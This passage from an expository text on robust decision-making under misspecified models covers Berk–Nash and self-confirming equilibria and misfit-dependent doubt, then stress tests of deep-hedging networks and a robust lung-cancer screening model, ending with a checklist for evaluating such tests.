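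In that example the closest model is the same whatever the agent does. In many problems it depends on the agent's action, because different actions produce different data. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo named the resting point in such problems a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's action is best under the models that come closest to explaining the results of that action. They extended the idea to Markov decision problems in 2021.

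### Why doubt fades in some formulations and lasts in others

The agent may keep doubting the approximating model even when the model is right and the agent's beliefs have settled. Whether the doubt persists depends partly on how the modeller discounts entropy.

In Hansen and Sargent's commitment problem, the agent's doubts about its model fade over time if payoffs are discounted but the entropy penalty is not. The opponent who distorts the probabilities weights a payoff t periods ahead by βᵗ, but the penalty for a given distortion is the same at every date. The opponent therefore acts at date t as if the penalty parameter were θ/βᵗ. This grows without limit, so the distortions shrink to zero.

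Their recursive problem discounts entropy and payoffs at the same rate, so each date's opponent faces the same trade-off and the distortion never shrinks.

The next table compares the two for β = 0.995 and a worst-case model that initially shifts a normal shock by 0.1 standard deviations. The detection error at each date is for a test that uses all observations up to that date.

| Observations | Shift, entropy not discounted | Detection error | Shift, entropy discounted | Detection error |
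|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

With undiscounted entropy, the detection error levels off at 0.31 because the total relative entropy between the models is finite. Even with an endless record, one could not reliably tell them apart. The worst-case model is absolutely continuous with respect to the approximating model, which means that any event with probability zero under the approximating model also has probability zero under the worst-case model. This holds even for events that involve the whole infinite future, so the two models must agree about long-run averages.

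With discounted entropy, the average shock tends to 0 under the approximating model and to −0.1 under the worst-case model, so an endless record would be enough to tell which is right. The agent therefore keeps guarding against a model that its data would eventually rule out.

Hansen and Sargent regard lasting doubt as an advantage because it allows decision rules that do not change with the date. Under commitment, Whittle's rules change over time and approach those of an agent that trusts its model. Fading doubt suits a modeller concerned about an error built into the model at the start, while lasting doubt makes more sense if the economy can depart from the model in a new way at any date.

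### Actions that never produce the evidence against them

An agent can have accurate beliefs about everything it observes and still repeat an inferior action, because it never observes what the better action would do. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's action is best given its beliefs and has the results those beliefs predict.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study an ambiguity-averse agent who faces fixed but unknown outcome probabilities. The agent has smooth ambiguity preferences, updates one prior by Bayes' rule and plans around its own later choices. They prove that beliefs and actions converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability one, provided that at least one model the agent still considers possible eventually matches the truth in everything the agent will observe.

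The proof works because the agent has a finite number of actions. After some date, it takes only actions that it will repeat infinitely often. It learns the results of these actions exactly, so repeating them gives it no new information, and it must be choosing them for their immediate payoffs. The actions it has abandoned may still be better than it thinks.

One of their examples uses an urn in which exactly one third of the balls are black. The share of yellow balls is two thirds, one third or zero, and the agent considers these equally likely. In each period it bets on black or on yellow, wins 1 if it is right, and sees only whether it has won. A bet on black always has a one-third chance of winning, so it reveals nothing about the share of yellow balls.

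Suppose the true share of yellow is two thirds and the discount factor is 0.39. With an exponential φ, smooth ambiguity is the same as T2, and the agent's behaviour depends on θ2 as follows.

| θ2 | First bet | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Yellow | Yellow with probability 2/3, black with probability 1/3 |
| 1 | Yellow | Yellow with probability 2/3, black with probability 1/3 |
| 0.5 | Black | Always black |

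The agent that tries yellow keeps betting on it if the first bet wins. If the first bet loses, the agent lowers its estimate of the share of yellow, returns to black and never learns of its mistake. It then wins a third of its bets instead of two thirds. This can happen even to an agent that is neutral towards ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion makes it more likely, and with θ2 below about 0.84 the agent never tries yellow.

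Battigalli and colleagues prove this pattern for problems in which only one action has ambiguous results. With the same prior, the ambiguity-averse agent settles at least as quickly as the neutral one. Whenever the ambiguity-averse agent ends up with the best action, so does the neutral one. The degree of ambiguity aversion affects how likely the agent is to reach each possible resting point, but not which resting points are possible.

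The same can happen to a monopolist that sets a price. Suppose that at a low price it earns a margin of 10 and sells to 90 per cent of customers. At a high price it earns a margin of 15 and sells either to 80 per cent of customers or to none, which it considers equally likely. Its expected profit is 9 at the low price and 6 at the high price, but the high price would earn it 12 if demand is strong. A seller that dislikes ambiguity will give up on the high price sooner, and it can never learn from its sales at the low price whether that was a mistake.

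Battigalli and colleagues also show that this outcome cannot occur if the agent receives the same information whatever it does. Its actions then converge to one that is best under the true probabilities. A modeller can check this by asking whether the record the agent would collect under its present policy could reveal that another policy is better.

### Doubt that responds to the evidence

So far, θ has been constant or has changed on a fixed schedule. Lanzani instead lets it depend on how well the agent's models have explained the past. The agent applies an entropic penalty within each of its models, as with T1, and averages the results using its Bayesian beliefs. It sets

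1/θ = (log likelihood ratio)/(ct),

where t is the number of observations and c is a positive constant. The ratio compares the best fit that a much wider class of models could achieve with the best fit among the agent's own. If one of the agent's models is right, the average ratio falls to zero and the doubt disappears. If none is right, the average converges to the relative entropy between the truth and the closest model.

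In the coin example, the agent's closest model has a relative entropy of 0.081, so θ settles at c/0.081. The agent believes tails has a probability of 0.6, or log odds of 0.405, and bets on tails only if 1/θ is at most 0.405. So for any c below 0.2, it doesn't bet and avoids losing 0.2 per toss. If the true probability of heads were 0.4, the agent's doubt would vanish, and it would bet on tails and gain 0.2 per toss.

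Lanzani proves that, for a suitable c, an agent using this rule never has an average payoff much lower than it could guarantee in the worst case, and does close to the best possible if one of its models is nearly right. Any rule that responds consistently more strongly or more weakly to a poor fit lacks one of these two properties in some problems. The next table gives the long-run result when none of the agent's models is right and its behaviour settles.

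| How doubt depends on misfit | Long-run behaviour | Coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero relative to the average misfit | Full trust in the closest model (Berk–Nash) | Bets on tails |
| Proportional to the average misfit | Robust choice with θ = c/relative entropy | Stays out if c is below 0.2 |
| Grows without limit relative to the average misfit | Max-min over every outcome the models allow | Stays out |

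The agent in the last row overreacts to small errors. It abandons a model that is nearly right and acts on the worst case.

Lanzani applies the rule to a worker who mistakes a progressive income tax for a flat one. In a small example, the worker can earn 1 at no effort cost or 2 at an effort cost of 0.4. The average tax rate is 25 per cent on the lower income and 50 per cent on the higher, so the payoffs are 0.75 and 0.6. A worker who earns 2 sees a rate of 50 per cent, assumes it applies to all incomes, and expects only 0.5 from earning 1. The worker therefore keeps working too hard, and this behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

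Tax bills also vary at random, and the worker thinks this variation has twice its true variance. The closest model therefore misfits by 0.097 per period, which creates doubt. Doubt counts more against the higher income because its tax bill is more variable. By Lanzani's formulas, the worker switches to the lower income if c is below about 2.9. Lanzani states that c is 10 but uses a level of doubt that requires c to be about 0.1.

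The correction happens only because the worker is also wrong about the variance. At a constant income, a flat rate can match the average tax bill exactly. If the worker also had the variance right, the models would fit, the doubt would fade, and the worker would keep working too hard. Responding to misfit therefore protects an agent only from errors that show up in the data its own actions produce.

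Some evidence suggests that people act on this kind of doubt. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40 per cent of people had beliefs that matched a flat-rate simplification of the tax schedule, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it. The theory predicts such a gap, though people may have other reasons for not acting on their stated beliefs.

Behaviour under Lanzani's rule may never settle. A central bank might follow a cautious policy whose results its models fit well. Its doubt about the models then falls until it tries a more aggressive policy. If the models fit the results of that policy poorly, doubt rises and the bank returns to caution. Lanzani uses this cycle to explain recurring swings in monetary policy that Sargent documented.

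In Lanzani's model, outcome probabilities depend only on the agent's current action, so there is no hidden state that changes over time. The guarantees also don't cover bandit problems for impatient agents, because an agent with good data on one arm may still be wrong about another.

### Learning correctly and never acting

In the two-regime example, an agent can pass the first two checks and still never choose the better action. Suppose the regime switches with probability 0.1, the signal arrives whatever the agent does, and the approximating model is exactly right. The influence of the filter's starting point fades over time, and the filter gives the correct probability of Good at every date.

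In a single choice, an agent with θ2 below about 0.40 never takes the risky action, because its cutoff is above 0.924, the highest belief that repeated "ups" can produce. Under the belief-only recursion, the agent never takes it in the repeated problem either, however long it observes. If the agent always plays safe in the future, the future is worth 0 in both regimes, so today's cutoff is the same as in a single choice and playing safe is again best.

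The threshold for θ2 is 1 divided by the log odds of the highest possible belief, so it depends on how often the regime switches.

| Switching probability | Highest belief in Good | θ2 below which the agent never takes the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed regime) | No limit below 1 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.789 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.18 |

If the regime is fixed at Good, the log odds rise by 0.339 per signal on average. Even an agent with θ2 = 0.1, which needs log odds of 10, takes the risky action after about 30 signals.

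In the switching regime, the agent with θ2 below 0.40 earns 0 because of its caution. An agent that took the risky action after every "up" would earn 0.2 per period on average, and one that trusted its filter would earn at least as much.

Unlike the agent that always bet on black, this agent receives every signal whatever it does, so lack of evidence is not the cause. Battigalli and colleagues' condition for reaching the best action does not apply, because it assumes that the unknown probabilities are fixed, in which case the agent's uncertainty about its own results eventually disappears. In the switching regime, uncertainty about the state never disappears, and a constant θ2 penalises it at every date.

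At θ2 = 0.40, the worst-case belief for the risky action lowers the highest possible belief in Good from 0.924 to 0.076, the belief that an endless run of "downs" would produce. The agent could detect this distortion if it later learned the past regimes, since Good would have held about 92 per cent of the time when the filter gave it a probability of 0.92. An agent that set θ2 by a rule like Lanzani's would find that its models fit and doubt them less, so θ2 would rise. Once θ2 was far enough above 0.40, the agent would start to take the risky action after long runs of "up".

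## Testing a policy when the hidden state shifts

The convergence checks relied on the assumption that the approximating model correctly describes how the regime changes. A policy can pass them and still do badly when the regime changes in a way its model rules out. The direct test is to let the policy learn in one regime, change the regime, and measure the losses that follow.

Suppose that in the two-regime example Good holds for 20 periods, typically producing 14 "ups" and 6 "downs", and the regime then turns Bad and stays Bad. The table compares four agents. Two use a filter that treats the regime as fixed, and they enter the Bad regime with 8 more "ups" than "downs". The other two use a filter that allows switches with probability 0.1, and they enter with the highest belief in Good that this filter can reach, 0.924. Each agent treats each date as a single choice.

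| Filter | Doubt | Average number of signals before the agent first stops preferring the risky action | Share of periods it plays safe if the regime stays Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed regime | None | 20 | Close to 0 |
| Fixed regime | θ2 = 1 | 17.5 | Close to 0 |
| Switching regime | None | 3.4 | At least 9% |
| Switching regime | θ2 = 1 | 1.4 | At least 30% |

In Bad, the surplus of "ups" shrinks by 0.4 per signal on average, so the first agent takes 20 signals to lose it. The entropic penalty barely helps the second agent, because it raises the cutoff by only one net signal. Most of the improvement comes from the filter. The last column shows that reacting faster also causes more false alarms.

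### Two ways to simulate an uncertain volatility

Mueller and colleagues ran a test of this kind on hedging. A bank that sells an option owes the buyer a payment that depends on a share price. It hedges by trading the share so that its trading gains offset the payment. The right position depends on the share's volatility (how much its price moves), which the bank cannot observe and has to infer from past returns.

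In their main experiment, the option is a straddle, which pays the distance between the share's price after 64 trading days and its price at the start. A neural network chooses the position each day. It reads the returns one at a time and carries an internal summary of them from day to day. The network learns from simulated price paths, and nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Mueller and colleagues trained it in two simulators:

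- **Fixed volatility.** The simulator draws one volatility for each path and keeps it to the end.
- **Redrawn volatility.** This is the refresh latent model introduced earlier, with a redraw probability of 0.01 per day. About 53 per cent of 64-day paths contain no redraw.

Both simulators use the same distribution of volatilities and differ only in whether the volatility can change. Ambiguity about the volatility vanishes in the first simulator, where it is fixed, but remains in the second, where it can change.

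### The stress test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate 128 days of prices and split them into two halves. Rescale the price to 1 at the start of each half.
2. Train the network to hedge one straddle in each half, minimising the sum of the two risks. It starts the first half with no information about the volatility and the second with 64 days of returns.
3. For the test, set one volatility for the first half and another for the second, and measure the risk on the second straddle.
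4. Repeat this for each pair of volatilities on a grid.

The volatility changes exactly when the second straddle begins, so the earlier volatility has no effect on how hard that straddle is to hedge. If the risk on the second straddle still varies with the earlier volatility, the cause must be what the network inferred from it. The risk on the first straddle separately shows how well the network hedges before it has learned anything.

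Both networks passed that first check. A standard hedging formula that used the average volatility was slightly better than the networks when the true volatility was between 12 and 17 per cent a year, which is close to the average, and much worse further away. The networks differed only after the volatility shifted. When the new volatility was near the old one, the network trained on fixed volatility came close to a hedger that knew the true volatility, but otherwise it did not. It did worst when a calm period gave way to a turbulent one, and it was less robust after a long first regime than after a short one. The risk of the network trained on redrawn volatility depended little on the earlier data.

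### Averages that hide the difference

Mueller and colleagues also tested both networks on ordinary paths from the two simulators. The figures below are risks as a percentage of the initial share price, and lower is better.

| Test | Trained on fixed volatility | Trained on redrawn volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, fixed volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Ordinary paths, redrawn volatility | 10.19 | 10.15 |
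| Pair of volatilities that most favours redrawn training | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Pair of volatilities that most favours fixed training | 5.42 | 5.93 |

On ordinary paths, the two networks perform almost equally, even in the simulator where volatility can change. Redraws are rare, and a new volatility is often close to the old one, so most paths look like fixed-volatility paths. A difference of 1.5 on 3 paths in 100 adds only 0.045 to the average, about the size of the gap in the second row. Comparing the two policies only on simulated averages would therefore suggest that the choice of training hardly matters.

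Because the share price has no trend in these simulations, trading cannot change the straddle's average payment. Every figure in the table includes this payment, so the percentage differences between the networks understate how much their hedging differs.

Redrawn training makes the network more cautious, which raises its risk when volatility is low throughout (last row). The largest reduction in risk from redrawn training, 1.48, is almost three times the largest increase, 0.51, but these are the extremes of a grid and don't show how often either case occurs. If only those two cases could occur, redrawn training would have the lower average risk when the case with the 1.48 reduction had a probability above about 0.26.

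The pattern was similar in two other problems. In one, the uncertain quantity was the correlation between a share's price and its volatility. In the other, it was the volatilities and correlation of two shares.

| Problem | Pair that most favours redrawn training (fixed against redrawn) | Pair that most favours fixed training (fixed against redrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of price and volatility | 18.47 against 16.98 | 21.41 against 21.46 |
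| Two shares | 4.77 against 3.79 | 0.81 against 1.16 |

The results also depend on the probability of a redraw. If it is very small, the network behaves like one trained on fixed volatility. If volatility changes every day, the network hedges poorly even when nothing shifts. For many values in between, including 0.01, the network hedges a first straddle nearly as well as one trained on fixed volatility and has a much lower risk after a shift.

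### What the network inferred

The networks never compute a filtered belief explicitly, so Mueller and colleagues checked whether the networks represent one implicitly. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the logarithm of the current volatility from the hedging network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the state must contain information about the volatility.

The probe's error fell as training progressed, although the training only rewarded good hedging. In the trained networks, the error kept falling almost to the end of a path with fixed training, while with redrawn training it fell at first and then levelled off above zero. The exact filters for the two simulators behave the same way.

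The researchers then raised the volatility of a single path from 10 to 30 per cent. In the network with redrawn training, the implied estimate moved quickly towards 30 per cent and its uncertainty widened, as expected of a filter that allows for regime changes. The other network's estimate moved more slowly and was less accurate, yet its uncertainty stayed narrow.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the hedging decision may not use all of it. The stress test is stronger evidence because it measures what the network does.

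### Other robust methods that treat the unknown as fixed

Redrawing the unknown quantity also matters for other robust methods. Mueller and colleagues show this with an exactly solvable problem in which an investor chooses how much to put into an asset whose average return, or drift, is unknown. The drift is 36 per cent a year for five years and then drops to −16 per cent.

With their parameters, an investor that treats the drift as fixed estimates it at about 33 per cent on average when the drop comes. Five years later its average estimate is still +10 per cent, so it is still buying. An investor that expects the drift to wander has a lower average estimate before the drop, about 22 per cent, and its average estimate turns negative about 160 trading days afterwards.

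The researchers also tried two methods that guard against the worst case within a fixed range of drifts. A max-min investor never invests if the range includes zero, however likely a positive drift may be, and it does not learn. An investor that minimises its largest regret, meaning the utility it loses by not knowing the drift, does learn, but it becomes less cautious as it learns. Over a long horizon it behaves at almost every date as if it knew the drift, and in the test it also failed to adapt to the drop.

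Another possible remedy is to keep the simulator but hide data from the policy, for example by showing it only the current share price. Mueller and colleagues argue against this because such a policy may look prudent in calm periods but hedge too little in turbulent ones, which it fails to recognise.

### A test on share prices

Simulated shifts show how a policy fails, but not whether real markets shift often enough for the failure to matter. Mueller and colleagues therefore used market prices for the shares that were in the S&P 100 at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2025. Each test covered 128 trading days after a 32-day warm-up.

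They repeated the exercise for ten types of option and compared the networks with two standard hedging formulas. One formula weights all past returns equally when estimating volatility, and the other gives recent returns more weight.

| Options | All periods |
|---|---|
| Call, put, straddle, strangle | All four methods perform similarly, with fixed training slightly ahead |
| Bull call spread, butterfly, digital, risk reversal, up-and-out call, down-and-out put | Redrawn training has the lowest risk, often by a substantial margin |

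The researchers then looked only at the tenth of test windows in which volatility changed most, measured by the ratio of its highest to its lowest 21-day value. Redrawn training again did best overall. The formula that favours recent returns now beat fixed training, in which the network had learned to rely on its estimate, on five of the ten options.

This is better evidence than the simulations, because nobody designed the shifts to suit either method. The researchers fixed the list of shares before the test period began, and other measures of risk led to the same conclusion. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because the windows overlap, shares tend to move together, and ten years contain only about 20 separate periods of 128 days. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) describes a more severe version of this problem in its own test, which used a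 single real price path. That left no data for choosing settings and exposed the results to chance differences between training runs.

### Objective, actions and retraining

The networks minimise a spectral risk measure, which sorts the possible losses and gives larger weights to the worse ones. With the setting used here, the worst loss counts about 55 times as much as the best. The weights depend on a loss's rank, not on its size as in an entropic risk, so the results do not test any particular θ1 or θ2. The objective also treats uncertainty about the volatility like any other chance event, with no separate adjustment for doubt about the filtered belief. Mueller and colleagues argue that the case for simulating a changing state does not depend on the objective, and they found the same pattern when they trained a network to minimise variance.

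The bank's trades affect neither the volatility nor the returns it sees, so it gains nothing by experimenting. The researchers say their principle does not suit problems in which actions produce information. A robot in a new room, for example, should explore to reduce its uncertainty.

They also trained each network once and never updated it. A bank might instead refit the distribution of volatilities every day, retrain on fixed volatility and use only the first position the new policy recommends. This would probably narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test it because it would need a new network for every share and date. The policy would still be trained as if volatility will not change again. If the bank can also trade options, the policy may therefore take positions in a calm period that lose a lot of money if volatility rises.

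All of this evidence comes from hedging, apart from the investment example, and the hedging experiments ignore trading costs.

### Two other recent tests

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. It trains a hedging policy against an opponent rather than redrawing a parameter. The opponent can give more weight to the price paths on which the policy does badly and can also distort the paths themselves. In the experiments, the reweighting uses the same exponential tilt as the opponent in multiplier preferences.

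The simulation has eight successive blocks of paths, over which the long-run volatility rises from 20 to 40 per cent and the share's average return also rises. The policy was trained on the first five blocks, its settings were chosen on the sixth, and it was tested on the last two. The measure is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

| Training | Conditions never change | Last block after gradual change |
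|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.629 | 8.992 |
| Opponent reweights paths | 3.629 | 8.128 |
| Opponent distorts paths | 3.543 | 7.811 |
| Opponent does both | 3.543 | 7.268 |

Robust training lowers the risk by 2.4 per cent if conditions never change and by 19.2 per cent if they do. Reweighting helps only if conditions change. As in the hedging stress test, a comparison without a shift would have missed most of the benefit. With trading costs, the reduction in the last block falls to 6.6 per cent.

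Schneider and colleagues also ran a test with an entropic objective on five large American shares. They fitted separate price models to 2008–2019, 2020–2023 and 2024–2025, and used them for training, choosing settings and testing, respectively. Training against both kinds of distortion lowered the entropic risk in six of ten comparisons, but it also lowered the average profit in all six. In three others, ordinary training did better in the model used to choose settings, and in the last, robust training did not help. This is weaker evidence about dangerous shifts, because the paths were simulated from the fitted models and all five shares were less volatile in the test period than in the period before it.

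The second test comes from medicine, where actions do affect what the decision maker learns. Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026), in *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, model a heavy smoker whose cancer state is hidden. Each year from age 50, a doctor either orders a scan or waits. A scan gives a better signal than waiting for symptoms and can catch cancer early, but it can also raise false alarms. The robust policy guards against errors in the probabilities that cancer develops and progresses.

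Li and colleagues tested the robust policy in 300 versions of the disease model with randomly altered probabilities. At the best setting, it added about 0.04 years of healthy life per woman and 0.05 per man, or roughly two to two and a half weeks. It also led to more scans. Among men, there were about 12 fewer lung cancer deaths per 100,000 and 5,667 more false alarms.

However, most of this gain may have little to do with robustness. The improvement for men was 0.0475 years when the researchers barely altered the model and 0.0482 years when they altered it most. If the ordinary policy were optimal for the original model, no other policy could beat it there. The gain in nearly unaltered models suggests that the approximate solution method left the ordinary policy short of the optimum, or that the simulation differed from the original model. The hedging experiments pass the equivalent check,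 since each network does best in the simulator it was trained in, though only by a little.

The result calls for further caution because Li and colleagues identified the best setting from the same simulations they used to measure the gain. That setting also lets the opponent move up to 85 per cent of the probability in each yearly transition, which is hard to defend as a plausible error. The altered probabilities hold for the patient's whole life, so the test covers a wrong model but not a shift after the policy has learned.

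### A checklist for judging such a test

- **Start without a shift.** The policy designed for the test conditions should win or tie. If it loses, suspect the solution method or the simulator.
- **Let the policy learn first.** Vary how long it watches the first regime before the change, because a cautious start does not guarantee lasting caution.
- **Cross the regimes.** Try every earlier regime with every later one, and report the largest cost of robustness as well as the largest gain.
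- **Include two benchmarks.** One should know the true regime, and the other should be a simple rule that forgets old data.
- **Separate the data.** The modeller should choose the penalty, or the probability of a redraw, on data that play no part in the final test.
- **Count independent episodes.** Thousands of overlapping windows may contain only a few real shifts.
- **Match the intended use.** If the users would retrain the rival policy in practice, the test should retrain it too. If actions produce information, the test should let the policy experiment.
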